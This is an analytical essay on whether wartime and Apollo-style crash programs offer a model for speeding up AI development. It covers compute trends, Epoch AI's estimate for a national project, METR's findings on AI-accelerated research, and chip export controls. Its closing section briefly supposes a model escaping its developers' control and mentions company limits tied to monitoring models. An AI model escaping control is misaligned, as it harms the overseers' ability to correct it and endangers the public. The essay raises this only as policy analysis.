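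Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, accepts that few wartime production plans were useful afterward, with atomic energy perhaps the main exception. He suggests that success made engineers more confident and companies more willing to pay for research. His evidence includes his father, a rubber chemist whose successful patent applications averaged 0.8 per year before the war, 0.5 during it and 1.8 afterward. Rockoff found nothing specific from the war years in the later patents, and he thinks the increase was mainly due to the growth of his father's company. Confidence is also almost impossible to measure. Field replies that the same confidence may have helped lead the government into the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam.

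Wartime secrecy, by contrast, held some inventions back. In 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep their applications secret, and the office withheld each patent until the order ended. At the war's peak, these orders covered more than half of the patents in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials, and in some cases 90%. Gross found that affected companies that did not supply the government moved away from patenting in those subjects. The orders also kept products off the market and discouraged others from building on the inventions.

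The policy did hide the technology from enemies, so it may well have been justified. But the secrecy meant that the war delayed civilian uses of some technologies whose military use it had sped up. An estimate of the speedup that measures only the time to first military use will miss that delay.

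## Which conditions produced large speedups, and do they hold for AI?

Of the seventeen crash programs below, nine brought a technology forward and eight did not deliver one:

| Program | Result | Enough existing knowledge | Testable goal | Buyer accepts waste | Idle money and talent | Overlapping stages | Relaxed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave radar | 1–4 years sooner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
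| Atomic bomb | 5–15 years sooner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penicillin from mold | 2–6 years sooner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic rubber | About 10 years sooner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic computer | 2–6 years sooner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Not needed |
| V-2 missile | Up to 10 years sooner, little military use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
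| American moon landing | At least 15 years sooner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| COVID-19 vaccines | 3–9 years sooner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small attack drones | 5–10 years sooner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| German uranium project | No reactor | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Synthetic penicillin | No practical process | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
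| Nuclear bomber | Never flew | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Soviet moon landing | All four rockets failed | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| War on cancer | No general cure | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HIV vaccine | None licensed | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Synthetic fuel | Under 2% of the goal | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Shield against a massive missile attack | Abandoned | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

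All nine programs that gained time had enough existing knowledge, a testable goal and a buyer who accepted waste, while none of the eight failures had all three. Existing knowledge was enough if researchers could list most of the remaining steps at the start, which cancer researchers could not do in 1971. A goal was testable if the builders could find out fairly soon whether they had reached it. A shield against Soviet missiles did not meet this condition because nobody could test it against thousands of warheads.

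The other conditions don't distinguish the successes from the failures well. Six of the eight failures had idle money and talent, which a government could redirect without stopping equally urgent work. Germany built the V-2 without such spare resources. Overlapping stages saved time only if the central idea worked. The builders of the nuclear bomber, for example, completed a hangar but never a usable reactor. Relaxed rules usually meant quick contracts, pooled patents or shorter reviews, but in Germany they also meant working prisoners to death.

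Seventeen cases are very weak evidence, especially since five of the nine successes were American programs in the same war, backed by the same rich economy. Those five are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The ratings also depend on hindsight. In December 1941 nobody had achieved a chain reaction, and a cautious observer would have rated the knowledge behind the atomic bomb as only partly sufficient. The bomb would then have had the same ratings for knowledge, goal and buyer as the nuclear-powered bomber, even though the bomb succeeded and the bomber failed.

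### Limits of the wartime model

Gross and Sampat accept that nobody can say for certain which features of OSRD were essential, because nobody can rerun the war without them. They also list advantages the United States had that may be missing in another crisis. Its economy was running at a high level while Britain's and Germany's were under attack. The country had more than a year to prepare before it entered the war. And American science was small enough for Vannevar Bush and his colleagues to know most of the best people.

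They think OSRD's methods suit a government that is the final buyer, controls how the technology is used, and can specify what it needs. The Army and Navy met that description. AI's buyers are mostly companies and individuals, so a government program could build a system but have little say over its use.

In a 2023 essay, Gross and Sampat also object to treating the Manhattan Project as the model for every urgent problem, since it was only one part of a much larger research effort. They note that in 2020 the United States had a crash program for vaccines but nothing similar for diagnostics, treatments or safety in schools. An AI program could easily repeat this mistake by putting far more effort into building the most capable model than into testing it, guarding it from theft or defending against its misuse.

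### The six conditions in late 2026

AI developers already have a method that works, which is to train larger models on more data with more computing power. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text, and a number called the loss measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

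Part of this speedup may be catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of research at once. That could account for the new pace. At 0.022 a year, the loss fell by about 0.09 over the four earlier years. If nearly all of that came in the first two, the normal pace was about 0.044 a year, and two lost years would leave a backlog of 0.09. Adding nine months of normal progress gives 0.12, the same as nine months at the new pace. But this works only if OpenAI made almost no progress in 2024 and 2025. Either way, the existing method was still producing better models in late 2026.

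Researchers know much less about how to control such models. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, cites "our uncertainties about alignment" as a reason for caution. A crash program to build a more capable model would therefore start with far more knowledge than one to build a model people could safely trust.

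The goal is also harder to test than it seems. In many calls for a national program, the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match people at every kind of mental work. No single test could show that a system does this. A government could instead set a target for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, but a model could meet the target and still disappoint, just as the V-2 rocket met its target for range but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

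For AI, the buyers who accept waste are companies, and in 2026 they were accepting a great deal of it. But companies expect profits, which makes them less steady buyers than an army at war. The companies in the American synthetic fuel program left when oil prices fell, and AI companies could likewise cut back if customers paid less than the companies hoped.

AI most clearly lacks the idle money and talent that made earlier speedups possible. In 1940 OSRD could recruit physicists who had been studying cosmic rays or atomic nuclei. The people best able to advance AI already work on it, and companies compete for every advanced chip. The stages of AI development do overlap, since companies order chips and power before they know which models will need them. Governments could relax rules on land, power lines and power plants, but few rules have held back the research itself, so relaxing those would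 save less time than it did with vaccines.

### More money than Apollo

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, Fortune reported in October. That is about 2.4% of American output, while spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% and on NASA at 0.8%. OSRD's research contracts for the whole war totaled a little over $9 billion in today's money, or about five days of the four companies' planned spending.

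The comparison overstates the effort to develop AI. Some of the $740 billion pays for warehouses, ordinary computing services and buildings abroad, and many of the new chips will be used to answer customers' questions instead of training new models. But even if only a third of the money counts as AI development, the companies are matching NASA's peak share without a crisis or a government program.

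More money from the government would therefore save little time. Another 0.4% of output is about $122 billion, which would raise the four companies' spending by about 16%. If computing power rises in proportion to spending, and the largest training runs normally grow fourfold each year, the extra 16% would equal about six weeks of growth. The gain would be smaller if chipmakers couldn't supply the additional chips at the same price.

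A government could contribute more through its authority. It could pool rival companies' chips, give data centers priority for electrical transformers and turbines, and override objections to new power plants. It could also keep buying if investors lost confidence.

### Epoch AI's two-year estimate

In July 2025 Berg and Ho, of the research institute Epoch AI, estimated how far a national project could bring forward the growth of training compute. They imagined that the American government would start the project, pool the private sector's chips, and spend the same share of output as NASA at its peak, or $244 billion a year for three years. They then calculated the largest training run this could pay for:

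0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

The first 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three yearly purchases, each buying 30% more computing per dollar than the last. Nvidia's H100 chip performed about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar of its price, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. The 0.4 is roughly the share of their top speed that chips reach in practice, and less precise arithmetic doubles the rate.

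A second method added up the hardware that American companies would own if current trends continued, equal to about 27 million H100s, and gave 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest training run at the time, xAI's Grok 3. Training runs usually grow fourfold each year, so companies on their own would need about four and a half years from Grok 3's release in early 2025 to reach that size. They would get there in mid-2029, so the project gains a little under two years.

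About one of the two years comes from pooling the companies' chips, which would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. Most of the other year comes from putting nearly all of those chips into one run. The budget adds little, since $244 billion a year was already in line with the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies. Gaining the full two years would be severely disruptive, because for 100 days hardly any chips would be left to serve customers or test new ideas.

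Berg and Ho did not predict that such a project would happen. They warned that a war could interrupt Nvidia's supplies, that sudden demand would raise prices, and that engineers need time to learn to run much larger systems. Their two-year figure measures computing power, not how much more capable the resulting model would be.

The imagined program would have cost $732 billion over three years. The four companies later planned to spend roughly that much in 2026 alone, without such a program. The United States had not pooled its companies' chips by December 2026, so the gain of about a year from pooling remains theoretically available. The rest of the estimate is out of date because companies were scaling up faster than it assumed.

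### Factories, power and training runs

Three serial bottlenecks limit how much faster any program could go. The slowest is building chip factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there around the end of 2024. Each batch of chips then takes months to pass through hundreds of steps. A crash program could pay for more factories, but for its first two or three years it would mostly divide up the output of existing ones.

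Builders can supply power sooner if they accept expensive shortcuts. Berg and Ho calculated that their giant run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7, assuming chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. Power plants above 3 gigawatts usually take about five years to build. But American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and a government could direct much of it to one region. The plants would cost only about $8 billion, so the project could pay a large premium for speed. By comparison, xAI built its first Colossus data center (unrelated to the codebreaking machine) in just over four months, when 16 months would have been fast for a similar project.

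Training also takes time. Before a very large run, developers do smaller ones to find out what goes wrong at each new size, and they need the results of one before they can design the next. If a 100-day run requires three trial runs of 40 days each, the sequence takes 220 days. Extra chips could make every run larger, but engineers would still have to wait for each trial to finish. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

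### AI that speeds up AI research

AI models now write code and run experiments for the people who build the next model. None of the earlier programs made a product that could do its own engineers' work. Synthetic rubber, for example, did not help anyone design rubber factories.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. It examined internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the tests, and drops to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing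 power was not the cause, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders cannot properly check how much AI R&D at Anthropic has accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A doubling is plausible, but the public numbers alone would also fit a much smaller change.

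If progress really has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR and was not involved in the Anthropic study.) Suppose a third of normal progress comes from more computing power and two thirds from better software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to contribute five thirds for the total to double, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If the two contributions were originally equal, software has to improve three times as fast.

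Software research requires both labor and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the labor, so going 2.5 to 3 times as fast takes roughly six to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas run out first, but is very uncertain about the figure. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain. The closeness of these two figures is only mildly reassuring, since people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

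The benefit of a national project is harder to predict when AI speeds up AI research. If pooling chips adds as much progress as companies used to make in a year, and companies now move twice as fast on their own, the project saves only six months. But a project could also use its early lead to build AI that is better at research, and so pull further ahead. Radar and vaccine programs could not extend a lead in this way.

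METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power must hold research back, but he still thinks a shortage could slow research later. In earlier programs, removing one bottleneck usually exposed another, which gives some reason to share his caution. Once American chemists had enough butadiene, for example, the shortage of natural rubber for blending became the limit.

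### The case for a national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It asked for multiyear contracts and the Pentagon's highest priority rating, DX. *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a newsletter essay, explains that this rating would let the government buy chips, transformers and AI services before other customers, but not seize them. General Groves had similar power over materials for the atomic bomb.

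The essay criticizes the commission for justifying none of this in a report of nearly 800 pages. The report did not say who would run the project, which company's technical approach would win, or whether foreign researchers could take part. These objections still stand, but the essay's doubt that better models would need data centers costing $100 billion now looks mistaken.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI lab employee, made a fuller case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the government would take charge of AGI in some form by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts and joint ventures rather than formal nationalization. He compared the likely change of mood to March 2020, when the United States went from ignoring COVID-19 to shutting down within weeks. His main reasons were that startups could not stop Chinese spies from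 stealing their models, and that no CEO should control such a powerful weapon.

Those are arguments for control more than for speed. A secure site, vetted staff and a military chain of command might well be worth having, but they would slow most researchers down. Los Alamos worked quickly despite tight security, but Klaus Fuchs still gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

### Why centralizing could slow the work

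Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* accepts that combining Western computing power would speed up development, but adds that other effects could cancel the gain. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might also respond by speeding up its own work.

Merging companies also removes parallel paths. If three companies each have an independent 40% chance of reaching some advance within a year, there is about a 78% chance that at least one will succeed. A merged laboratory that chose a single approach would need the same 78% chance to do as well, and more computing power might not raise its odds that far. Its leaders could keep several teams, as Groves did with his uranium plants, but they would give up part of the benefit of pooling.

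In the space race, however, rivalry among designers held back the Soviet program. Rivalry among companies is more useful when each can pay for its own attempt, as the leading AI companies could in 2026. A merger would therefore probably save less time than one would expect from pooling their chips, and a badly run merger would lose time.

### Apollo as the alternative

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes a public program modeled on Apollo. It argues that AGI would be useful in thousands of fields, so a secret project aimed at one decisive weapon would miss most of its value, and that secrecy would reduce public trust. The program would pay for education, safety research, new kinds of AI, data and energy, and would apply AI to medicine and government.

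This is a reasonable list of public investments, but it lacks the clear endpoint that made Apollo work as a crash program. Kennedy asked for a landing by a certain date, and anyone with a television could see whether it happened. Like the war on cancer, a program to make AI trustworthy and useful to everyone would have no clear point at which it was finished.

Officials have kept using the nuclear comparison. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons thinks the comparison correctly draws attention to how much power a few people hold. But a president decides whether to launch a nuclear weapon, whereas once an AI company releases a model to the public, many different users may do harm with it. She wants the government to have more time to deal with those threats, but the promise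 of a second Manhattan Project is to build AI faster.

### What the Genesis Mission is for

The White House announced the Genesis Mission, a large US AI program, in November 2025 to apply AI to science. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes its goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade, which works out to about 7% growth a year.

The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists the mission's fields as energy, basic discoveries and national security. The department is connecting supercomputers, laboratories and data collections so that AI systems can use them together. Several agencies contribute to the roughly $5 billion cost (Washenko, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, 2026). The first year's awards went to 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission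 Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

Five billion dollars is less than 1% of what the four big companies planned to spend in 2026, so the program can hardly change how fast the most capable models improve. It could still shorten the path to other technologies, such as new materials or medicines. Its target is hard to test, because nobody agrees on how to measure scientific productivity, and Zhang reports a dispute over whether the department was taking money from other research to pay for it. (Darío Gil, who runs the program, denied this.)

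### Chips as a lost supply

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Like the United States after it lost its rubber supply in 1942, China has a government willing to pay for an inefficient substitute. But China has lost access more slowly and less completely, so its companies have more time and somewhat less reason to hurry.

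Chips are also much harder to replace than rubber. American chemical companies already knew how to build large plants and had rights to a German process. The most advanced chips require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines commercially. ASML and its suppliers took decades to make the method reliable. Chinese engineers will not get that experience from published science, just as the US Army could not get its ammonia plant working from published science in 1918.

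China can work around part of the shortage. Chessen and Martell point to its use of older chips in greater numbers, more efficient programming, and plentiful data. If a domestic chip does a quarter of the work of a restricted one and uses half as much electricity, matching the restricted chip takes four domestic chips and twice the power. China can supply that power more easily than most countries because it has been adding generating capacity about five times as fast as the United States. American rubber producers made a similar substitution when they used grain alcohol in place of refinery gas that other war programs needed.

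The restrictions have probably sped up China's chip industry while slowing its AI development, which depends on the chips. The same thing happened with rubber, when American drivers went without new tires while the synthetic industry grew.

### When the technology is the danger

Radar, penicillin and COVID-19 vaccines were responses to dangers they hadn't caused. AI could itself cause the crisis, for example if a model escaped its developers' control or helped someone attack a power grid. The first response might then be to stop or restrict AI development. Chessen and Martell attribute 11 American deaths in 70 years to nuclear power, yet fear of radiation and nuclear weapons greatly slowed its spread.

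AI companies have begun discussing limits before any such crisis. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed that each company adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models considerably more capable. But after a serious accident, a government that needed rules within days might well start with a measure that companies already used.

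Fear of a dangerous technology can also speed up its development. The Allies built the atomic bomb because they thought Germany might build one first. If an AI accident frightened Americans while China had a model almost as good as theirs, the government might restrict companies' public releases while funding a faster military program. Which response prevailed would probably depend on whether officials were more afraid of the technology or of China.

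A war over Taiwan would be a different kind of crisis, because it would give governments strong reasons to want better AI while cutting off the supply of new chips. The effect would be large because that supply has been growing so fast. If a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, a year without deliveries would leave it with half as many as it had expected, and two years with a quarter. Unlike a stockpile of rubber, which gets used up, the existing chips would keep working for several years, and researchers could keep looking for ways to use them better. But new factories elsewhere would take years to replace Taiwan's, so early in the war even a government with unlimited money would have fewer chips than it would have had in peacetime.
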